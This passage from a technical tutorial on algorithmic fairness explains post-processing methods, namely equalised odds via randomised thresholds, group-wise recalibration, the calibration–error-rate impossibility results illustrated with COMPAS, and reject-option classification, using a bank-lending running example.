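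The table shows the best solutions for the running example, again assuming equal costs and rates that change evenly between thresholds. Where several solutions are equally good, it shows one of them.

| Permitted gap r | Group A: false positive rate, true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate, true positive rate | Total error | Randomness needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20%, 60% | 20%, 60% | 30% | Yes, in A |
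| 5 points | 15%, 65% | 20%, 60% | 27.5% | Yes, in A |
| 7 points | 13%, 67% | 20%, 60% | 26.5% | No |
| 10 points | 20%, 80% | 30%, 70% | 25% | No |

When r is zero, A's rates have to come down to B's ROC curve, but a permitted gap lets them stop short of it. Each extra point of gap lets the bank make better decisions in A, until at about 7 points A's rates lie on its own ROC curve and a fixed threshold of about 0.59 produces them without randomness.

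With a permitted gap of 10 points, the bank uses fixed thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B, and the total error returns to its original 25%. The original gap in true positive rates was 20 points, so the bank has halved its breach of equalised odds without losing accuracy. This is partly luck, because lowering B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 happens to leave B's error unchanged. In Cruz and Hardt's illustration, a permitted gap of 5 points was enough to remove the randomness. The gap needed to do this depends on how far apart the groups' curves are, and it will be large if the model predicts one group very badly.

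### When one group loses and the other gains nothing

Under exact equalised odds, the bank in the running example turns away 50 more good borrowers in A, but this doesn't lead to any more loans in B. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for making a better-off group worse off without helping the other group. The term comes from moral philosophy, where the levelling-down objection is that someone who values only equality must prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people do better than others.

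Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can find more of those cases by flagging the Black patients about whom the system is least certain, but this also raises more false alarms. Eventually, further flagging reduces accuracy too much. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by flagging fewer white patients, which means missing cancers it would have caught without finding any more among Black patients.

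Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the usual practice of choosing the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness criterion. Reversing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain some of these. The most accurate solution therefore tends to lower the better-off group and raise the worse-off group until they meet, rather than raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level.

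They ran tutorial code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In each case, the advantaged group's results got worse as the disadvantaged group's improved. Those tests used a training-time constraint and a method that reweights the training data, so the problem is not unique to post-processing. They acknowledge that a loss for one group does not by itself show that the loss was avoidable.

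Exact equalised odds is a clearer case because B in the running example does not improve at all. Hardt and colleagues reply, as they do for equal opportunity, that the cost gives the bank a reason to collect better data. The incentive is stronger here because a bank that neglects even a small minority loses money on all its customers.

This defence works best when the decision maker bears most of the loss and can improve the model. The bank loses the income from 50 good loans, but 50 reliable borrowers also lose their loans, and they cannot improve the quality of B's data. The defence is much weaker in cancer screening, because the patients bear most of the harm.

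The bank can sometimes choose who bears the loss. B's error rate is 30% at every threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, so the bank could instead give both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, with the same total error of 30%. Good borrowers in A would get as many loans as before, and 50 more good borrowers in B would get one. The bank would also make 100 more bad loans, 50 in each group. Having the bank bear the loss is closer to what Hardt and colleagues intended, although the people who default would suffer too.

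Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum standard that every group must meet. If the bank requires a true positive rate of at least 80%, it lowers B's threshold to 0.4 and can leave A unchanged. However, a minimum cannot make up for poor scores. No rule based on these scores can give B both a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. A low minimum can also leave a large gap between groups. If the bank required only 60%, it could keep the shared threshold of 0.5, and the full 20-point difference would remain.

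Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some circumstances. A college that spends lavishly on men's sport may be unable to afford the same for women, so equal funding requires spending less on men. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, in support of the couples who wanted to marry. By contrast, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them. Detecting one patient's cancer does not use up a benefit that another patient needs, so they see no such justification for levelling down in screening.

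### When identical people get different decisions

Two applicants from A with the same score and records can now receive opposite decisions because of a random draw. Applicants with very different scores can also have the same chance of a loan. In the earlier example, an applicant from A has a 23% chance whether they score 0.25 or 0.69.

Small and colleagues found the same problem in a version of the FICO data with a different scale. White borrowers with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with the lower score was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white borrower with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Borrowers between their group's two thresholds had a 50% chance if they were white and a 97.2% chance if they were black, and no score would give a borrower the other group's chance.

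Fixed thresholds, like randomised decisions, can treat similar people very differently. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 approves an applicant who scores 0.501 and refuses one who scores 0.499. Randomness can reduce this difference if the chance of approval rises gradually with the score. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that a suitably randomised threshold can give similar people similar chances, and uses a linear program to find the most accurate one. The usual two-threshold rule lacks this advantage because the chance of approval still jumps at each threshold.

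Another reply is that fixed rules would be worse. Exact equalised odds requires group A to operate below its own ROC curve, and a fixed rule based on the score can do that only by refusing some people in A while approving others who score lower. A lottery at least gives people with equal scores an equal chance. Someone who thinks identical applicants must receive identical decisions will accept neither reply and should reject exact equalised odds whenever the groups' curves do not meet.

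If the bank does use a lottery, it has considerable freedom over who enters it. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) proved in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* that the best rule randomises only between options whose costs are exactly tied once they include a penalty for breaking the fairness constraints. For a group held below its own curve, approval and refusal are tied for every member, because the bank's cost depends only on the group's two error rates and every rule that produces those rates is equally good.

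Small and colleagues use this freedom to replace the fixed probability with a smooth curve that rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. They tried four curves on the FICO data. Under the new rules, the white borrower with a score of 49.5 was between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the error rates remained almost exactly equal.

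Favouring people with higher scores did not make the decisions more accurate, because equalised odds fixes the group's error rates at the level of the worst-predicted group, and those rates determine its accuracy. A smooth rule therefore discards as much information as the old one did. If it favours higher scores between the two old thresholds, it must compensate by also randomising decisions beyond them, so some people who used to be certain of a decision will now depend on chance.

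*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) selects which decisions to change by testing for individual bias rather than at random. If someone in the disadvantaged group would have received a different decision had they been recorded as a member of the other group, the method gives them that decision. Across six prediction tasks, this consistently reduced both individual bias and the gap in approval rates, whereas flipping decisions to equalise odds sometimes made individual bias worse. The method aims for similar approval rates, so it is not a substitute when the goal is equalised odds.

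A decision-maker can also keep the probabilities without making a separate random draw for each person. One approach uses a hash function, which turns an applicant's details into a fixed number that looks random, so the same application always gets the same decision. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) shows that the standard version of this approach can give similar people opposite decisions, because a tiny difference in their details can produce a completely different number. It recommends drawing one random number for everybody and approving each person whose probability is above it, so that most pairs of similar people receive the same decision.

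The single draw matches A's error rates to B's only on average over many draws. Suppose the bank makes one draw a month and applies it to everyone in A who scores between 0.24 and 0.7. In 23% of months it approves all of them, which gives A a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 61%. In the other months it approves none of them, and the rates are 50% and 8%. In any one month, the two groups' error rates may be further apart than before the adjustment. If the bank wants consistent decisions and similar error rates every month, it would do better to allow a gap of 7 points and use fixed thresholds.

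## Recalibrating scores group by group

Recalibration changes a bank's scores so that 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment in every group, whereas thresholds and random flips change only the bank's decisions. Recalibration is most useful when the bank passes its scores to loan officers.

### Testing calibration within groups

The bank sorts each group's members into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share who repaid. A reliability diagram plots the share who repaid against the average score, and the points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. The table shows this comparison for the running example, assuming scores are spread evenly within each band.

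| Score band | Average score | Share of A who repay | Share of B who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.85 | 86% | 86% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 79% | 75% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 40% | 50% |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 13% | 25% |

The bank has to run this test separately for each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the groups are combined. In the band from 0.4 to 0.5, the scores are too high for A and too low for B, yet 46% of all applicants repay, which almost matches the average score of 0.45.

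Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarise such a table with the expected calibration error. They apply it to a model's confidence in its predicted class, but it works equally well for one group's scores:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of the group in the band) × |share who repaid − average score|

The result is about 6 percentage points in A and 5 in B. The maximum calibration error is the error in the worst band alone, which is 14 points in A and 10 in B.

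Both measures are noisy in small samples. The formula adds absolute differences, so chance errors in different bands cannot cancel out. With 500 people in a group, even a perfectly calibrated score would have a measured error of about 3 points on these five bands.

### Four ways to repair the scores

Each of the four standard methods fits a function to one group's scores and outcomes in the adjustment set, then applies it to the scores of new applicants from that group. Two of them work on the log-odds of the score s, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), and convert the result back into a probability with the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

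| Method | New score | Numbers learned per group |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 |
| Histogram binning | Share of positives in the score's bin | 1 per bin |
| Isotonic regression | f(s), a step function that never falls | 1 per step, plus the position of each step |

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme or too close to 0.5. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes it away. In group A, a temperature of 0.5 turns scores of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45 into 0.78, 0.60 and 0.40, fairly close to the 79%, 65% and 40% who repay. However, no temperature can move a score across 0.5, so the method cannot raise B's 0.45 to the correct 0.50. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the best method for neural networks that classify images and text, because their networks were mostly overconfident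 and a temperature can fix that error.

Platt scaling adds a second number, b, which shifts all the log-odds up or down. In group B, a = 1.3 and b = 0.26 turn 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45 into 0.74, 0.63 and 0.50, compared with repayment rates of 75%, 60% and 50%. The bank finds a and b by minimising the log loss on the adjustment set, where y is 1 for a repayer and 0 for a defaulter, and q is the new score:

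log loss = −sum over people of [y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

When the loss is at its minimum, the group's average new score equals the share of its members in the adjustment set who repaid. Temperature scaling uses the same loss but does not guarantee this match.

Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the share of people in that bin who repaid. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error, but each new score depends only on the people in its bin. If the bank divides 500 people into ten bins of 50, a repayment rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Everyone in a bin also receives the same new score, which creates the ties that can force a bank to randomise near a threshold. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) warns more generally that recalibration can weaken a model's ability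 to separate positive from negative cases.

Isotonic regression fits the bins' boundaries as well as their values. It minimises the squared difference between new scores and outcomes, while never giving a lower new score to someone with a higher old one. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with each person in a separate bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the lower one has the higher repayment rate. Suppose six people, from lowest score to highest, default, repay, default, default, repay and repay. The second person's repayment breaks the order, so the algorithm merges that person with the next two. The new scores are 0 for the first person, 1/3 for the next three and 1 for the last two.

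Those two people now have a predicted chance of 100% because of two repaid loans, which shows how the method can overfit. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), they found that Platt scaling suits models such as boosted trees, whose scores have an S-shaped distortion. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps people in the right order, but it overfits more easily. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) reports that isotonic regression often produces miscalibrated scores. The paper's alternative, the Venn–Abers predictor, guarantees calibration but gives an imprecise probability instead of a single number. The imprecision almost disappears in large datasets.

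For a group with a few hundred people, Platt scaling is usually the safest choice. Temperature scaling fits one parameter instead of two, but it works only if the group's scores are consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident. Histogram binning needs few enough bins that each contains plenty of people, and isotonic regression is best kept for large groups.

### What recalibration changes

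After recalibration, a shared threshold means the same risk in every group. Suppose a default costs the bank 7/3 times as much as turning away a good borrower, so its threshold is 0.7. With the original scores, it approves 50% of the repayers and 8% of the defaulters in A, and 30% and 5% in B. If it recalibrates with the five bands in the table, everyone with an old score of at least 0.6 gets a new score above 0.7. The bank then approves 65% of repayers and 12% of defaulters in A, and 45% and 10% in B.

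The total cost of the bank's mistakes falls by about 6%, and good borrowers in both groups get more loans. The gap in true positive rates is still 20 percentage points. Recalibrating and then applying a shared threshold amounts to setting a separate threshold on each group's old scores. The bank chooses these thresholds to make the risk equal at the cut-off, which need not make the error rates equal.

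A shared threshold does not guarantee equal precision either. Of the approved applicants, 84% repay in A and 82% in B, because the average risk of applicants above the same threshold can differ between groups. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that no single threshold on calibrated scores can guarantee equal precision. They conclude that group membership can still matter after calibration, because turning a score into a yes or no discards different information in each group.

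Calibrated scores are still desirable because they remove a loan officer's incentive to take an applicant's group into account. An officer has that incentive if they know that a score of 0.45 means a 40% chance in A and a 50% chance in B.

Many models need little recalibration. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that training without a fairness constraint produces scores calibrated within groups in many settings. They also prove that a score violates equalised odds more strongly as it gets closer to the best available, so a bank cannot expect better training alone to achieve both calibration within groups and equalised odds.

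### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the similar rates Northpointe cited made the kind of gap ProPublica reported unavoidable.

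"Positive" means reoffending here, so a false positive harms the defendant. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × TPR of all members and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, which gives:

precision/(1 − precision) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their precision must differ. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. A tool with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups would have a precision of 68% for black defendants and 56% for white defendants. If the tool instead had a precision of 60% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, the false positive rate would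 be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

Under the equation, the conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or if the tool makes no false positives, since its precision is then 100% in every group. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adds that precision tends to matter more to decision makers and error rates may matter more to applicants, which helps explain why the two sides of the COMPAS dispute chose different measures.

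Precision describes decisions, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for calibration, which describes scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for positive cases in both groups, and the same for negative cases. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

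The proof is short. If a bank's scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let R be the average score of the group's repayers and F the average score of its defaulters:

p × R + (1 − p) × F = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p) × F = p × (1 − R)

Suppose half of one group and a quarter of another would repay, and repayers have an average score of 0.7 in both. Defaulters must then average 0.30 in the first group and 0.10 in the second to satisfy the equation. When base rates differ, the two groups can share the same R and F only if R is 1 and F is 0, which is perfect prediction.

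Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, shows that under equalised odds, the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the COMPAS base rates, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 30%, the tool would rate 45.3% of black defendants and 41.7% of white defendants as high-risk. This 3.6-point gap is much smaller than the 12-point difference in actual reoffending rates, which calibrated scores would have to reproduce in full.

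The theorem does not explain every gap in error rates. In the running example, the base rates are equal, so better data on B could close the gap while keeping the scores calibrated.

### Equalising one error and keeping calibration

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, ask how much of equalised odds a bank can keep if its scores must be calibrated. They measure errors directly from each person's score, s. The generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 − s among people who repay, and the generalised false positive rate is the average of s among people who default. If every score were 0 or 1, these would be the ordinary error rates.

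For a calibrated score, the equation above means that the two rates can only rise or fall together within a group. The bank can equalise one rate across groups, or one weighted sum of both, which Pleiss and colleagues call a cost. They prove that the bank cannot equalise two different costs when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect.

Their method, calibrated equalised odds, assumes that the bank cannot improve its scores for the worse-served group. It therefore raises the cost for the better-served group, by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members with that group's base rate. The share of people who lose their scores is:

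share = (worse group's cost − better group's cost)/(better group's base-rate-only cost − better group's cost)

The base-rate-only cost is what the better-served group would incur if every member had the base rate as a score.

Suppose the bank wants equal generalised false negative rates in two new groups, E and F. Half of E and 40% of F would repay. Repayers have an average score of 0.75 in E and 0.65 in F, so the rates are 0.25 and 0.35. If everyone in E had a score of 0.50, the proportion of the group who would repay, E's false negative rate would be 0.50. To match F, the bank therefore has to give that score to (0.35 − 0.25)/(0.50 − 0.25), or 40%, of E. If E has 500 people, 200 lose their individual scores, and E's false negative rate rises to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.35.

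The new scores are still calibrated, because half of any random sample from E will repay. But the two groups' other error rates move further apart. Defaulters' average score rises from 0.25 to 0.35 in E and stays at about 0.23 in F, so the gap grows from less than 2 percentage points to about 12.

The method also equalises average scores rather than decisions. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank refuses all 200 people whose scores were replaced, including anyone who originally scored 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves all of them. Either way, the groups' true positive rates may still differ.

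Pleiss and colleagues themselves object that the method only makes predictions worse for one group and chooses at random who bears the loss. A different way of choosing people might spread the loss more fairly, but they prove that no method can reduce it while keeping both calibration and equal cost. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise this kind of levelling down, which here follows directly from the two requirements.

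In some cases, the method cannot work. If F's cost were 0.55, withholding every score in E would raise E's cost only to 0.50. Pleiss and colleagues met this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalise generalised false positive rates. Even replacing every white defendant's score with the base rate would not have raised the white group's error to the black group's level.

They also tested two other datasets. On census income data, they equalised the generalised false negative rates of women and men, but the gap in false positive rates grew. On medical records of 906 adults, they tried to equalise a weighted error measure between middle-aged people and seniors, counting a missed heart condition as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups were already almost equal on this measure, so the adjustment did little harm. This was the only one of the three cases in which they considered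 the method viable. They say it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that collecting better data on the worse-served group would do more good than either adjustment.

### Attempts to reconcile the two aims

The theorems apply when one output must satisfy both criteria, the classifier must decide every case, and the base rates are fixed. Later researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by dropping one of these assumptions.

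In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates, which is possible if the threshold is known in advance. Suppose the bank can achieve a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both E and F, using random flips if necessary. In E, 70% of approved applicants and 30% of refused applicants would repay. In F, the figures are 61% and 22%. The bank can publish these four numbers as its scores. They are calibrated, and a loan officer who approves everyone who scores above 0.5 will reproduce the decisions with equal error rates.

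The method works only if everyone the bank wants to approve scores above the threshold and everyone it wants to refuse scores below it. With a threshold of 0.65, the loan officer would refuse everyone in F. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a suitable calibrated score exists exactly when, in every group, the repayment rate among approved applicants (precision) is at least as high as the threshold and the rate among refused applicants is below it. Better data make these conditions easier to meet.

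A score with two values per group discards a lot of detail, so Reich and Vijaykumar use a linear program to find the calibrated score closest to the original that still produces the chosen decisions. This involves changing some people's scores at random. On COMPAS, the method removed the gap in error rates at a threshold of 0.54 and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found their version of the problem impossible to solve on COMPAS, but they were trying to equalise average scores rather than error rates at a single threshold.

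Their second test used an American household survey to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The most accurate scores gave true positive rates of 79.5% for more educated people and 66.1% for less educated people. The method made both rates 72.7% and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. Equal opportunity without calibration produced the same loss, so keeping the scores calibrated did not add to it. When sensitive features were removed from the model instead, the loss rose to 0.591 and the true positive rates fell to 60.3% and 51.8%, although the false positive rates also fell.

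Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that precision still differs between groups, as it does in E and F. The method also depends on the loan officer using the expected threshold. The method can allow for a range of thresholds by keeping all scores out of that range, but this makes the scores less accurate and a solution harder to find.

Canetti and colleagues let the classifier pass some cases to another decision maker. They choose these cases so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in every group. Suppose everyone in E and F has a calibrated score of either 0.8 or 0.2. Half of E and a third of F score 0.8. If the bank defers a sixth of each group, taking only high scorers from E and only low scorers from F, 40% of the people left in each group score 0.8. Any shared rule then gives both groups the same error rates, the same precision and the same repayment rate among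 refused applicants.

This works because the remaining people in the two groups have equal base rates, which is one of the theorem's exceptions. However, the bank must defer some people because of their group and score, even when the model is fairly confident about them, and someone else must decide whether they get loans. Canetti and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, deferring only white defendants, only black defendants, or an equal share of both. They note that the process as a whole still cannot equalise all four measures in general. They suggest that it might count as fair in another sense if the second decision maker never made mistakes, but few banks or courts have such a decision maker.

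*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops the assumption of fixed base rates. It studies people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as paying a tax, knowing that a classifier will judge them. Compliance has a different cost for each person, and someone complies if:

cost ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

The stakes are how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than with an unfavourable one. An institution can equalise the error rates by randomising decisions, then change the stakes for each group until both groups comply equally often. The groups then have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, so their precision is also equal.

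In one example, compliance costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and an average of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Without an incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. If the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 30%, stakes of zero for the first group and 2.5 for the second bring compliance to 50% in both.

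This replaces one kind of unequal treatment with another, because the same decision now has different consequences for different groups. The paper shows that equal stakes can sometimes equalise precision. If costs in the first group have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, giving both groups the same strong incentives brings compliance to 84% in each. But if compliance is harder for one group across the whole range of costs, as in the first example, only unequal stakes can equalise precision.

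These results come from a mathematical model, and the paper does not test them on data. They also hold only if people know how the classifier will treat them and can respond. An institution might be able to use them for taxes or benefits, but changing the stakes cannot alter a defendant's past crimes or a patient's diagnosis.

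## Reject-option classification: reversing decisions near the cut-off

Reject-option classification, which Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012, changes only the least certain decisions, whereas a random flip can take a loan away from an applicant who scores 0.95. The bank draws a band around its threshold, approves everyone in the band from the disadvantaged group, and refuses everyone in the band from the advantaged group. It leaves all other decisions alone. The usual aim is demographic parity.

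Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, extended the method and explained the reasoning behind it. They supposed that the people who made the decisions in the training data first judged each applicant on merit, then added a little for one group and subtracted a little for the other, perhaps unconsciously. A small bias cannot change the result for a very strong or very weak applicant, so the people it harmed should mostly be near the threshold.

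This argument assumes that the recorded outcomes may be wrong, whereas equalised odds takes them as correct. That assumption is plausible for hiring or university admissions, where the record is itself somebody's decision, but less so for loans, because repayment does not depend on anyone's opinion of the borrower.

### Two thresholds tied to one number

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the band around it has half-width w. The bank refuses members of group A inside the band, so they need a score above 0.5 + w. It approves members of group B inside the band, so they need only 0.5 − w. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, describe the method as a pair of group thresholds that move symmetrically. Reject-option classification is therefore a special case of group thresholds in which w sets both thresholds.

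The table shows what different half-widths do in the running example, again assuming that rates change evenly between thresholds.

| Half-width | Approval rate (A, B) | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 40% | 80%, 60% | 20%, 20% | 25% |
| 0.032 | 46%, 46% | 75%, 66% | 17%, 26% | 25.6% |
| 0.057 | 43%, 51% | 71%, 71% | 15%, 31% | 26% |
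| 0.1 | 38.5%, 60% | 65%, 80% | 12%, 40% | 26.75% |

With a half-width of 0.1, the thresholds become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This overshoots, turning a gap of 10 percentage points in A's favour into one of 21.5 points in B's favour. The ten-person example in *Post-processing Algorithms* overshoots too. Its original model approves all six citizens and one of four noncitizens, and a half-width of 0.2 changes this to four citizens and three noncitizens. The bank therefore has to tune the width on the adjustment set, where a half-width of about 0.032 would give parity.

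You can also read the band as a change in costs. With a half-width of 0.1, the bank acts as if turning away a good borrower in B cost 1.5 times as much as making a bad loan there, and the reverse in A. For a half-width of w, the ratio is (0.5 + w)/(0.5 − w).

Kamiran and colleagues argue that the method loses as little accuracy as possible because it reverses the decisions closest to the threshold. If the scores are accurate, each of those reversals does lose the least accuracy, but the number needed to reach parity depends on how far each group's threshold moves. FairBayes, the shortcut for demographic parity, gives the same thresholds when the groups are equally large. When the groups differ in size, it needs fewer reversals because it moves the smaller group's threshold further. If A had 900 applicants and B had 100, with the same rates as before, the symmetric band would reverse about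 39 decisions to reach parity and FairBayes about 15.

### The original experiments

Kamiran and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones, including several of their own, on census records and a dataset about crime in different communities. They widened the band step by step and recorded accuracy and the gap in approval rates at each width. The table gives the best accuracy at a gap of 5 percentage points.

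| Dataset | Records | Gap in the recorded outcomes | Reject-option methods | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime (race) | 1,994 | 43 points | 77% | 67% |
| Dutch census of 2001 (sex) | 15,150 | 30 points | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| Adult, American incomes (sex) | 16,281 | 19 points | 84.8% | 84.5% |

The advantage is large only on the smallest dataset. The comparison also uses the best result from several versions of the method, whereas a bank must choose a version and a width before it sees new applicants.

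One of those versions trains several models and changes decisions where they disagree, so it does not need probability scores. Another uses situation testing, a procedure from discrimination law that compares how similar people from different groups fare. For a woman in the band, it finds the most similar men in the data and gives her the outcome that most of them had. It changes fewer decisions than the basic method does with a band of the same width. It performed about as well, but took almost four times as long on the Adult data.

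Accuracy in these tests means agreement with records that the method assumes are biased, so a successful correction could appear to reduce accuracy. Kamiran and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict economic status on the Dutch census of 1971 and tested it on the census of 2001, in which the gap between men and women was less than half as large. In this test, accuracy rose as the band widened until the gap in the model's decisions had fallen to about 20 points, and then declined. This fits their account of biased labels. But women's economic position changed a great deal in those thirty years, so the band may simply have corrected an out-of-date model.

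Lohia and colleagues tested the method on 25 random splits of each dataset. In five of six tasks, it brought the ratio of the groups' approval rates closer to 1 than their own method did. On the Adult data, it also lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. In some tasks it increased individual bias, because it treats people in the band according to their group.

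### Searching over the threshold and the width

The AI Fairness 360 toolkit, AIF360, lets the centre of the band move as well. Its search works as follows:

1. Try 100 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99.
2. For each threshold, try 50 half-widths, from zero up to the distance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. Apply each of the 5,000 pairs to the adjustment set, and calculate the balanced accuracy and a chosen fairness measure.
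4. Keep the pairs for which the fairness measure is between −0.05 and 0.05, and choose the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

The search tries 5,000 candidates but fits only two numbers, one more than the original method. Those two numbers can produce any pair of thresholds in which A's is at least as high as B's. In the running example, a centre of 0.475 and a half-width of 0.025 give thresholds of 0.5 and 0.45, the best pair for demographic parity. With two groups, the toolkit's version therefore fits as many numbers to the data as separate thresholds do. Kamishima and colleagues explicitly let the thresholds vary independently, and on the Adult data they reduced a gap of 17 points to almost nothing while accuracy fell from 86% to 84%.

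If no pair meets the fairness limit, the code issues a warning and selects the pair with the lowest value of the fairness measure. The measure is B's rate minus A's, so the lowest value is the most negative, which means the largest gap against B. This should rarely happen with the default settings, because a threshold of 0.99 refuses almost everybody in both groups and so meets the limit. It is more likely when a user narrows the range of thresholds, so the warning is worth heeding in that case.

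A newer version of the method in AIF360 uses a threshold of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.1 by default, and searches for other values only if the user asks. These defaults are the same values that overshoot in the running example.

### What a single band cannot do

A band can equalise one rate between the groups but generally not two. In the running example, a half-width of 0.057 equalises the true positive rates but opens a gap of 16 percentage points between the false positive rates, which were equal before. Moving the band's centre does not equalise both, because the two groups' ROC curves meet only at the corners.

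AIF360's average odds difference can hide this failure because it averages the signed gaps in the true and false positive rates. At a half-width of 0.032, B's true positive rate is 9 points below A's and its false positive rate is 9 points above, so the average is zero and a bank relying on this measure would wrongly think it had achieved equalised odds.

The user also has to specify which group is disadvantaged. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied six post-processing methods to 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, to test whether a college could correct a vendor's predictions of which students will finish their courses. Two of their implementations, including reject-option classification, treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were a minority, but the model already gave them the highest predicted chance of success,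 so the correction favoured a group that was ahead.

The positive label was also a problem. A student predicted to succeed does not appear on an adviser's list, so a "favourable" prediction can deny help to someone who is struggling. Before using the method, an organisation has to check which group is worse off and which decision benefits people.

DetoxAI, another toolkit, does not name a disadvantaged group. It tries 20 widths and, at each one, all four ways of assigning approval or refusal to the two groups inside the band. It then keeps the width and assignment with the best combined score for fairness and accuracy. With ten groups, there would be 1,024 assignments to try at each width.

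Even the best assignment would often fail with many groups, because a band provides only two thresholds. Suppose the bank has a third group, with an approval rate of 45% at a threshold of 0.5. If its scores are about as dense near the threshold as those of A and B, the half-width that brings A and B to 46% would move the third group's rate several points up or down. Either way, the rate would end up further from 46%. Software often doesn't support more than two groups anyway. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, restricted their benchmark to two groups partly because that is what AIF360 natively supports for all its methods. With two groups, reject-option classification was among the most reliable methods they tested, even when they trained the models on artificial records with noise added to protect privacy.

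### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

The name "reject option" comes from an older idea that Chow studied from 1957 onwards, in which a classifier declines to decide uncertain cases and passes them to a person, such as a loan officer. Kamiran and colleagues use the same band of uncertain cases but decide every case in it automatically.

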